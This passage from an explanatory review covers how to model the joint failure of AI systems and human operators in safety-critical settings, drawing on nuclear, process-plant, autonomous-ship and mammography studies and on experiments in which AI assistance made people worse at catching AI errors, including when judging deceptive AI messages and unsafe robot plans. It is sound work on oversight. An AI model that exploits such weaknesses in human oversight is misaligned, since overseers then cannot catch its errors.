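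A run passed if its scores fell within ranges taken from the historical accounts. For Three Mile Island, 10 of 23 usable runs passed, and for Chernobyl, 10 of 19 did. Another eight runs produced no usable scores. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to diagnose the accident correctly, compared with about 138 minutes for the real crew.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A run passed only if its delay was between 100 and 170 minutes, so the passing runs would have averaged about 135 minutes even if their delays had been spread evenly across that range. A hidden moderator also privately corrected characters who departed from history. In the Three Mile Island runs, it did this most often when characters reasoned better than the real crew had. Without these corrections, the simulated crew would have found the fault too early.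 It is hard to count the delay as a prediction when the moderator helped preserve it.

The model's training data may also have included accounts of both accidents, and the characters had the real operators' names. A simulation of two disasters can't produce an error probability, because it contains no cases in which similar crews coped. A convincing test would use unpublished simulator sessions, including successful ones. The researchers would run the simulated crews without a moderator and compare their failure rate with that of the real crews. The Halden valve scenario would make a good pilot, though its results are public.

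Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose using simulation while the plant is running. A computer model of human thinking estimates how the operator is coping, and a language model uses IDHEAS-ECA's factors to estimate their current error probability. If the risk is too high, the system restricts the AI's autonomous actions and requires human approval. This addresses the criticism that static estimates go out of date. But the system relies on the estimate most when the operator is doing badly, and it then asks that same operator to make a decision. A language model that misreads the plant could also misjudge the danger of its own advice. The estimates need to be checked against how often operators actually fail before anyone relies on them to decide when to restrict the AI.

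### Is the number worth having?

Some critics think the idea of a human error probability is a mistake. Erik Hollnagel, who created FRAM, argued in *Human reliability assessment in context* (2005) that analysts had borrowed it from machines without good reason. A pump has its own failure rate, but he argued that human work can't be divided into parts the way a machine can, and that failures come more from variation in the circumstances than from any error rate attached to an action.

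The valve experiment supports much of this. Half the crews failed overall, but that 50% rate doesn't describe either the crews with the wrong indicator or those with the right one. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao and colleagues similarly criticize methods built around individual tasks for leaving out how team members silence or defer to each other.

Defenders can reply that the experiment supports using probabilities that depend on the circumstances, which ATHEANA and the Bayesian methods try to supply. They can also point out that a plant's owner can't put off deciding whether to install the AI, and that leaving human failure out of the risk model amounts to assuming people are perfect. Skogstad and colleagues say that as long as risk analysis is done on systems with people in them, analysts will need some way to include those people. Even they think AI may be a good opportunity to move to dynamic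 methods, which simulate how a situation develops.

Hollnagel's objection is strongest against a single number taken from a table and never questioned, and weaker against an estimate that an analyst uses to find out what matters. Suppose the AI misdiagnoses one burst tube in 100, and the owner will accept a joint failure in no more than one in 1,000. The operator's check can then fail at most 10% of the time. The SPAR-H estimate of 4% meets that limit, but its range extends to 15%, and with high dependence the figure is 52%. These numbers can't be trusted to the nearest percentage point, but they do show that refining the 4% would be wasted effort until someone has found out how the operator behaves when the AI is wrong.

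## Putting people and AI into one risk model

A human error probability covers one person doing one task. To estimate how often a whole system causes harm, an analyst has to combine that probability with the AI's failure rate, the reliability of the equipment and the frequency of dangerous situations. The table compares four methods, each of which depends on an assumption that can affect the estimate more than the numbers the analyst enters.

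| Method | Inputs | Output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of protection analysis | How often trouble starts and how often each safeguard fails | Accidents per year | Safeguards fail independently, and any one of them is enough |
| Human-System Interaction in Autonomy | A sequence of events, the tasks behind each event, and failure probabilities | Probability of each outcome, such as a collision | The analyst has found every point where one side's failure affects the other |
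| Enhanced hazard analysis with fuzzy sets | Expert grades for the reliability of people and automation | A grade of risk | The experts' grades and rules reflect how the system really fails |
| Socio-technical alignment multiplier | An ordinary risk estimate and a score for how well people, AI and organisation fit together | A higher or lower risk estimate | One number can represent that fit in every scenario |

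### When two layers are really one

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is common in the chemical industry. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts, lists the safeguards that could stop it, and estimates how often each one fails when needed. Multiplying these numbers gives the accident frequency:

$$F = f \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the starting event and each $p$ is the failure probability of one safeguard.

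Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years. An AI warning fails 10% of the time, and the operator who should respond fails 10% of the time. If analysts count the AI and the operator as independent layers, they will calculate 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one every thousand years.

This estimate is far too low if the operator acts only on the AI's warning. The tank then fails whenever the AI misses the rise in pressure, which happens 10% of the time. It also fails when the AI gives the warning but the operator doesn't respond, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The accident rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 a year, or one accident every 53 years, which is 19 times the first estimate even though the failure rates are the same.

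Dependence between the AI and the operator explains only part of the difference. By counting the warning as a layer of its own, the first calculation also assumes that a correct warning prevents the accident even if nobody responds to it. But a warning can't close a valve. The equation that Strigini and colleagues used for mammography avoids both mistakes, because it has separate failure rates for the operator after a correct warning and after a missing one:

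| Arrangement | Failure after a correct warning | Failure after a missing warning | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts the plant down itself, with the operator as back-up | 0% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Operator watches the gauges equally well with or without a warning | 10% | 10% | 0.010 |
| Operator notices half of what the AI misses | 10% | 50% | 0.014 |
| Operator acts only on the warning | 10% | 100% | 0.019 |

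So the original figure of 0.001 describes a different system, in which the AI can stop the event without help. Even with an operator who watches the gauges independently, the accident rate would be ten times that figure.

If the operator acts only on the warning, making either the AI or the operator perfect, but not both, would lower the rate from 0.019 to 0.010, which is still well above 0.001. An automatic relief valve that fails 5% of the time would lower the rate to 0.00095, provided it doesn't share a sensor with the AI.

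### A network of machine faults and human errors

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, applied LOPA to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure control fails. The "AI" here is conventional automatic control, because machine-learning controllers were still on trial in the process industries. Wen assumed that some disturbance is always present and counted four layers of protection, each with a probability of failure: the control system (1%), an operator responding to an alarm (10%), an automatic safety system (1%) and a manual shutdown (1%). Multiplying the four probabilities gives an accident probability of one in ten million.

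Two of those layers are human actions, and the same operator might perform both. An operator who has misunderstood the alarm is unlikely to be thinking clearly during the shutdown. If the analyst applies the "high" dependence level from the nuclear handbook described earlier, the manual shutdown fails 50.5% of the time after the operator has failed to respond to the alarm. The accident probability rises to about one in 200,000, 50 times the original estimate.

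Wen recognised that human actions in such plants depend on what the machines have done, and built a Bayesian network to represent the connections. The network includes failures of sensors, valves, power, communications and control logic, along with fifteen influences on the operator, such as fatigue, noise and time pressure. The equipment figures came partly from OREDA, a database of failures in offshore equipment, and partly from expert knowledge. The human figures came from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's collection of error data. The tables that connect one part of the network to another came from expert judgement.

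The network gave an accident probability of 7.6 in a million with all the inputs at their lower limits and 110 in a million with all of them at their upper limits. These are 76 and 1,100 times the LOPA figure for the same vessel.

A network like this can represent a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both the control system and the operator's display. But the numbers in its tables can still be wrong. In one example, noise alone produces a failure 2.1% of the time, heat alone 10%, and both together 100%. If the two effects were independent, the combined figure would be about 12%. Certain failure is a very strong assumption, even though noise and heat may well worsen each other's effects.

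Wen also compared the results with a version of the plant that has no operators, for which the accident probability was 8.15 in 10,000, and concluded that human participation compensates for AI failure. The comparison doesn't support this, because the calculation without operators uses probabilities of survival as probabilities of failure. The pressure sensor has a listed failure rate of 500 per million hours, or about 4.4 failures a year, so its chance of lasting a whole year is $e^{-4.38}$, or 1.25%. Wen's table gives 1.25% as its chance of failing, and the other five entries contain the same mistake. At these rates and without repairs, both the control system and the emergency shutdown would almost certainly fail within the year.

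The network's results also need checking. The chance that events reach the manual shutdown falls from 0.29% to 0.13% when the inputs move from their lower to their upper limits, although none of the inputs has improved. Wen says that such imprecise ranges are suitable only for comparing designs, and even that requires a network that responds sensibly when its inputs change.

### Following a failure from ship to shore

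An event tree starts with a dangerous event and branches at each later point where things could go well or badly. The probability of each branch can depend on the path that led to it. An analyst can therefore assign the operator one failure rate if the AI has raised the alarm and another if it hasn't.

The Human-System Interaction in Autonomy method (H-SIA) builds on this idea. Its developers designed it to analyse collisions involving ships that steer themselves while operators supervise them from shore. Ramos and Thieme (2019) describe the method in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety IWASS 2019*. The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram, a more flexible form of event tree that shows what could happen and in what order. A flowchart of questions about the ship's design and level of autonomy helps the analyst decide which events to include.

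The second part is a concurrent task analysis. The analyst turns each event into tasks for the ship and the operator, then divides those tasks until each one consists only of collecting information, making a decision or taking an action. Some tasks, such as watching the screens, run all the time. Others are interface tasks, where one side needs something from the other. The analyst marks these with arrows.

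Suppose a small boat crosses the ship's path. The ship has to detect it, work out that a collision is likely and alert the operator on shore. The operator has to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose a new course and send it back, and the ship has to carry out the command. If the ship's sensors miss the boat, the operator gets no alert and can discover the danger only through routine monitoring. Errors can also pass from the operator to the ship. An operator who misjudges the boat's speed may send a dangerous course, which the ship then carries out correctly.

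*A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, 2020) added fault trees to trace these failures. Identifying shared causes also affects the calculated risk. Suppose a radar fault with a 2% probability would blind both the ship and the operator. If the analyst enters it as two independent faults, the calculation gives a 0.04% chance that both are blind, instead of the correct 2%.

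The method depends heavily on who uses it. Ramos and Thieme acknowledge that different analysts may divide the tasks differently and identify different background tasks. If an analyst misses an interface, the later calculation will omit it too.

### Numbers for the ship model

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) estimates some of the missing probabilities using a simulator. Sixteen experienced navigators and sixteen regular video game players supervised a virtual version of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry designed to cross a canal in Trondheim. The ferry could avoid one boat by itself, but when a second boat approached, the participant had to take control in time to avoid a collision.

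The researchers varied the time available, the difficulty of the task and whether the system gave a warning. Participants supervised one ferry in light traffic in the easier task and three in heavy traffic in the harder one.

| Time available | Task | Warning | Takeovers that came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry | Yes | 0% |
| 20 seconds | One ferry | No | 25% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries | Yes | 25% |
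| 20 seconds | Three ferries | No | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Either | Either | 0% |

These results show why a risk model needs more than one failure rate for the operator. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, an operator supervises three ferries and has 20 seconds to act. The ferry misses the danger in 20 encounters. It detects the danger in the other 980, handles 931 of them by itself and asks for help with 49. At the failure rates from the experiment, the operator is too late in all 20 missed cases and about 12 of the requests, causing about 32 collisions. An analyst who applied the 25% failure rate for requests to both groups would predict only about 17.

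The percentages are very uncertain. With 32 participants and eight combinations of conditions, some probably rest on about four trials. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues nevertheless entered the observed percentages directly into a Bayesian network, so in their model nobody with 60 seconds ever takes over too late. A simple correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, would change zero failures in four trials to an estimated failure rate of 17%. Even this rough correction is safer than a zero, which removes the whole branch from the risk estimate.

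The network also leaves out experience, because the navigators and gamers did not differ significantly. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, so the model is not evidence that a ferry company can hire operators without experience at sea.

*Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload* (Liu and Che, 2026) addresses another source of dependence, operator overload. In its scenario, one operator normally monitors six ships. When the job demands more than the operator can manage, overload may cause several errors at once, such as misreading one piece of information and skipping another. The fault tree treats overload as a common cause of these errors.

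A master's thesis, *Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling* (2021), extended the ship analysis to calculate a collision probability. It modelled an unmanned cargo ship carrying fish food along the Norwegian coast, using shipping records for the traffic and OREDA figures for some of the equipment. The human data came from a study of autonomous underwater vehicles. The ship appeared very reliable and its operators likely to fail, but the thesis attributes the high human failure rate mainly to uncertain inputs. A designer who trusted the result might try to remove the operators from the system when the problem was a lack of data about them.

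### Grades in place of probabilities

Experts who can't estimate a failure rate may still be able to describe an operator as "fairly reliable". *Enhanced Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Kaber and Zahabi, 2017) extends hazard analysis to use this kind of judgement, grading the reliability of both the people and the automation with fuzzy sets. Fuzzy sets allow partial membership, so an operator's reliability can belong partly to "high" and partly to "medium".

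A small invented example shows how such grades can produce one figure. Suppose experts grade the operator's reliability as 0.5 medium and 0.5 high, and the automation's as 0.2 medium and 0.8 high. They assign a risk score of 1 if both are high, 2 if one is medium and 3 if both are medium. A common approach gives each combination a weight equal to the lower of its two grades, and uses the larger weight when two combinations have the same score. The weights for scores 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weighted average is

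$$\frac{1(0.5) + 2(0.5) + 3(0.2)}{0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2} = 1.75$$

This could help a team rank hazards before it has any data. But 1.75 isn't a number of accidents, so the team can't compare it with a limit of one accident in a thousand years. The 0.5 is the degree to which the operator's reliability fits the word "medium", not a 50% chance that the operator is unreliable.

The result also depends on rules that the experts could have written differently. In this example, an operator with separate gauges and one who relies entirely on the AI's warning could receive the same grades and therefore the same risk score. In the tank example, the operator who relies on the warning has almost twice as many accidents. The experts could add a grade for dependence, but only if they recognised that it mattered.

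It would be useful to have separate panels grade systems that already have operating records. If the panels disagreed, or if systems with worse scores didn't have more accidents, the grades would not be a good basis for choosing between designs.

### A multiplier for how well the parts fit

Adding a technical safeguard can change how people work. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that standard risk equations make this easy to overlook. They take Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences and multiply it by a new variable, socio-technical alignment:

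$$R = STA \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i\rangle\}$$

The multiplier can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce the risk. A value of 1 has no effect, and a higher value increases the risk. The analyst bases the value on three things: how clearly the AI's purpose and limits are explained, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the system, and how strong the organisation's training and safety culture are. All three must be good for the value to fall below 1. Flehmig and colleagues don't provide a formula for combining the three.

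Flehmig and colleagues present a case study on fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. When hydrogen leaks, an AI predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds. Its warning gives operators a chance to contain the leak before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compared a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. A conventional analysis would normally favour the second design because the AI would miss fewer leaks. But the researchers point out that operators might not understand the new monitor, or might not know what to do when it contradicts the AI, which could increase the risk.

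That concern is reasonable, but the case study doesn't test the multiplier. It is qualitative and gives no value for either design. Flehmig and colleagues say the case study isn't sufficient for formal validation.

The range from 0 to 2 is not based on measurements, and the upper limit looks too low. It implies that the worst possible fit between people and AI can at most double the risk. In the tank example, an operator who acts only on the warning has 1.9 times as many accidents as one who also watches the gauges, so this difference alone nearly reaches the limit. In the earlier reactor example, changing the rating of the AI's display from good to misleading raised the operator's failure rate from 2% to 67%.

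It is also unclear which probabilities the multiplier applies to. If it applies to the probability of every scenario, a value of 1.5 would make the probabilities add up to 150% instead of 100%. It would also raise the probability that an automatic valve sticks, even if the operators' training doesn't affect the valve. And an analyst who has already raised the human error probability to account for poor training would count the same problem twice.

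An ordinary event tree can show the effect that worries Flehmig and colleagues. Suppose the basic AI predicts 90% of dangerous leaks, operators contain 80% of the leaks it predicts, and the emergency shutdown fails in 1% of the leaks that operators don't contain. Out of 10,000 dangerous leaks, 28 lead to accidents. If the new monitor lets the AI predict 95% of dangerous leaks and the operators respond as before, the number falls to 24. If the extra information confuses them and they contain only 70% of the predicted leaks, the number rises to about 34.

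These figures are invented, but the calculation shows what to measure. The new design is safer only if operators still contain at least 76% of the leaks the AI predicts. Designers could test this directly in a simulator study, but could not determine it from a general alignment score.

Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can already include these influences, but fear that analysts will neglect them, so their three categories could work well as a checklist. To turn the categories into a multiplier, researchers would need to score many sites in advance, calculate each site's risk in the usual way, and compare the predictions with the accidents or near misses that follow. They could then use the ratio of observed to predicted events to estimate the multiplier and test whether the scores predict it.

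### Which failure rate to use for the AI

All these models need an estimate of how reliable the AI is. A published accuracy score is rarely suitable by itself because, as in the mammography example, it depends on the mix of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog, and 86% with the proportions reversed.

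The same problem would affect the tank warning. If its failure rate is 6% and the operator acts only on the warning, an accident happens about every 65 years. At 14%, one happens about every 44 years. The analyst therefore needs the AI's failure rate for each type of event and the demand profile of the plant where it will work.

Another complication is that one test can produce very different reliability figures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But they succeeded on an average of only 86% of question groups, where success meant answering four versions of a question correctly, four times each.

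The AI's failure rate for one decision about one question from this test is 2% to 4%, so it would be wrong to enter the remaining 14% as the chance that it fails on one case. The 14% is more relevant when safety depends on a long run of correct answers, as when an AI must read sixteen similar gauges before a plant starts up and one wrong reading could cause an accident. Neither figure transfers directly to a real plant, because the test consists of questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly.

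The results also show why running the AI again adds little protection. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in the test, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have failed all four tries on only about one question in four million. Instead, it failed all four on 2.1% of questions. A different model may not help much either, since the models often failed on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version.

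People seem to make different mistakes from AI models. In the categories Kelly and colleagues compared, models tended to do worse where people did better. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures. This suggests that a person could be a better second check than another AI. But the people in this study answered without seeing the AI's response, and some of that advantage may disappear if an operator sees the AI's wrong answer first.

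A model's reliability also depends on its settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed the sixteen-answer test on 80.5% of question groups at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort. If a company switches to the cheaper low-effort setting after the risk assessment, the estimate no longer describes the system it is using.

An analyst should also give missing answers their own branch in an event tree, separate from wrong answers, because an operator who receives no answer at least knows to check the gauges. Across all 18 models, 95% of failures were wrong answers, and most of the rest were refusals or responses that reached their length limit before giving an answer.

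## What controlled experiments have measured

To fill in an event tree, an analyst needs to know how often the operator fails once the AI has failed. Experimenters can measure this rate directly because they know the right answers and can choose how often the AI is wrong. But most experiments on people and AI test whether AI improves people's average performance, and the published results often leave out how often people fail when the AI is wrong.

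### Three results for every case

Experimenters should record for each case whether the person alone, the AI alone and the person using the AI were right, because average accuracy doesn't show which of the AI's mistakes people corrected. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The AI was therefore wrong on 27% of the reviews, and people using it were wrong on 31%. They may have repeated all of the AI's mistakes and added a few more, or corrected all of them and gone wrong only on reviews that the AI had right. The rate at which people failed when the AI failed could be anything from 0% to 100%.

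The same experiment had a bird-recognition task, in which the AI again scored 73% but the pair scored 90%. The AI was wrong on 27% of the pictures and the pair on only 10%, so at most 37% of the AI's errors can have gone uncorrected. The averages set a useful limit here only because the pair did so well.

Measuring how the person performs alone is just as necessary. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians with an AI aid reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40% when it was wrong. The aid may have misled them, or it may have been wrong about the children who are hardest for anyone to diagnose. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how clinicians do on the same children without the aid.

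A person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without AI, so experiments that compare the two have to compromise. Researchers can compare two groups of people, but the groups may differ. They can have the same people judge each case again later, but people are inconsistent. In a British trial of a mammogram-prompting tool, readers saw every film with and without the tool, at least a week apart. Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% of the readers' decisions changed between the two readings, and some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the tool. Researchers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which gives a clean comparison on every case but changes how people work.

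### Average gains and losses

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 measurements of effect from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each effect as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a $g$ of −0.23.

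The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

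*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The newest review gives little support to the idea that this was the start of an improvement as AI got better. That review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find papers and extract results, yielding 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g$ = −0.35).

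Both reviews compare the pair with whichever member scored higher in the same experiment. The higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate that member's true performance, so a small part of the measured loss may be an artefact.

The larger problem for risk analysis is that only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a score for the AI alone. For more than nine in ten comparisons, we therefore can't tell whether the AI would have done better without the person, let alone how the person handled its mistakes. Even with average scores for the person, the AI and the pair, a pair could improve overall while getting worse at catching errors, and the averages would not show it.

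### Better on average, worse on the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them related to AI oversight. People had to judge, for example, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. Three people answered each question alone, three others answered it with one kind of AI help, and three more answered it with a second kind. In all, 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as the human answer.

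Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the other 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%.

In the earlier laboratory example, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A less accurate judge can therefore be better at catching a model's errors. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the people overall.

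Shi and colleagues then tested whether AI could help people judge. Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The figures for questions the model got right can be derived from the published results.

| Help | Questions | People alone | People with help |
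|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, the average score rose by two points, but people did worse at catching the model's errors. On questions the model got wrong, the human failure rate rose from 64% to 78%. Out of every 1,000 questions, the number that both the model and the people got wrong rose from about 234 to 286.

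The same thing happened with unsafe robot plans, which is more worrying. People working alone correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, but those who had Sonnet's suggestions rejected 81.2%. The share of unsafe plans that people failed to reject therefore nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 18.8%.

One question from the set shows how this can happen. People had to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The replies were almost the same, except that one ended by asking about a film the user had seen. Nobody could see the earlier conversation. Gemini broke the problem into small questions and answered that the user had not mentioned a film, so the reply asking about one was partly irrelevant and the other was better. All three people who saw these answers agreed with Gemini. The three who worked alone chose the reply the user had preferred.

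On the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions. The method was meant to give people the parts that the model was unsure of, but people mostly checked the model's answers.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the change. Their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. Some groups were small, with only 11 people judging the robot plans without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the other conditions. A different model gave each kind of help, so the effects of the method and the model can't be separated. "Sonnet wrong" means that Sonnet got the question wrong by itself, but it sometimes gave the person a different answer. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people.

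Shi and colleagues also found two mistakes in their data that had distorted the results. On one dataset, the group without help mistakenly included older ratings, so it had about seven answers per question instead of three. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so the comparison made help look worse than it was. On another dataset, a program had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but almost none of those given with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the help on that dataset. They corrected both mistakes before publishing, but other experimenters could easily make them.

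### Cancers that the tool missed

The 2004 mammography experiment, by a group at City University in London, had raised the same problem two decades before. Its 20 readers used a tool that had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group. They added one after the readers found only 52% of the cancers, because they needed to know whether the films were simply hard. Nineteen other readers then saw the same films without the tool:

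| Film | Right decisions with the tool | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompt in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some prompts | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 94% | 88% |

The films were hard to read. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were practically invisible. Excluding those six, readers with the tool found 33% of the unprompted cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

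Alberdi and colleagues think that the missing prompts misled readers. The table also fits another explanation, because the readers with the tool were less willing to recall anyone, including women whose cancers the tool had marked correctly. If using the tool had only halved the second group's odds of recalling each woman, they would have found 82%, 49% and 30% of the three types of cancer, close to what the first group found. Only the shortfall on unprompted films, where the first group found 21% of cancers rather than 30%, points specifically to missing prompts. Without the invisible cancers, it shrinks to 33% against 37%.

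The tool may have caused that general reluctance, perhaps by making readers feel that less was at stake if they let a doubtful film go. But the first group may already have been more cautious about recalls. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they added the second group afterwards.

Still, the experiment provides the number needed for a risk model. On the 20 cancers that the tool missed, readers failed 43% of the time without it and 61% with it. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding rates were 63% and 79% for Sonnet, and 64% and 78% for Gemini. In all three comparisons, the failure rate without the AI was at least 70% of the rate with it. This fits the seven clinical studies described earlier, in which clinicians had made the mistake before seeing the AI's answer in 74% of joint failures.

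An analyst who can't run a full experiment could start by collecting cases that the AI is known to get wrong and giving them to people who don't have the AI. Their error rate on these cases would probably be too optimistic, but much less so than their error rate on ordinary cases.

### Readers who gained and readers who lost

In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the earlier British trial, in which 50 readers saw 180 films, to see whether the lack of a significant average effect concealed gains for some readers and losses for others. They measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They measured each reader's ability by

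$$s = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalled without the tool and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader correctly did not recall. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The researchers then estimated the chance that a reader of given ability would find a cancer of given difficulty, with and without the tool, and took the difference as the tool's apparent effect. Among the 44 weaker readers, the tool raised the share of the 45 easier cancers found by 1.6 percentage points. Strong readers are most valuable on the hardest cancers, but the six strongest found 40% of the 15 hardest without the tool and 14.5 points fewer with it, a drop of more than a third.

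The tool also did worse on the hard cancers, correctly prompting only 27% of them compared with 82% of the easier ones. Readers who relied on it for a film with a hard cancer therefore usually got no correct prompt.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after looking at the results. The estimated loss comes from six readers and 15 films, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. People selected for an unusually good score also tend to do a little worse the next time, with or without a tool. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because ability as they defined it had no statistically significant correlation with the share of cancers a reader found. But the p-value was 0.08 with only 50 readers, which is weak evidence that no correlation exists. Someone should repeat the study with the dividing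 lines fixed in advance.

If the pattern is real, a hospital can't base its risk estimate on the average reader in a trial, because the same tool might help a clinic with many inexperienced readers and harm one staffed by specialists.

In another mammography experiment, by contrast, experience seems to have given some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received a suggested category for each film. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, a much larger fall than among very experienced readers.

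The two findings can both be true. Dratsch and colleagues' AI gave an answer that an unsure reader could copy, whereas the British tool only marked places to look. The weaker readers in the British trial also found only 29% of the hard cancers without the tool, so their detection rate had less room to fall.

### Biased advice and explanations

None of the mammography groups saw explanations of the AI's output. Regulators have suggested that explanations would help people catch a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly, as described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart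 failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were as causes.

The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with the AI's ratings. Three of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by training it to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

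| Model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have shown clinicians that the model was biased. In patients over 80, for instance, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Yet clinicians who saw the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of the heat maps could be between a further loss of 2.7 points and a recovery of 7.2. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery, but not a partial one large enough to matter to a hospital.

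Whether this AI helps overall depends on how often it is biased. Without heat maps, the 2.9-point gain from unbiased ratings and the 11.3-point loss from biased ones cancel out if about one case in five gets a biased rating. The experimenters used biased ratings in half of the AI cases. This was sensible for measuring the effect of bias, but the average across those cases would be a poor estimate of the AI's effect at any particular hospital.

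The Michigan result also helps explain why the reviews' findings differ. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but in their 2026 review, people gained more from an AI that gave explanations. Explanations may raise average performance by persuading people to accept correct answers, which would appear as a benefit in most experiments without making anyone better at noticing a wrong answer.

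### Remedies

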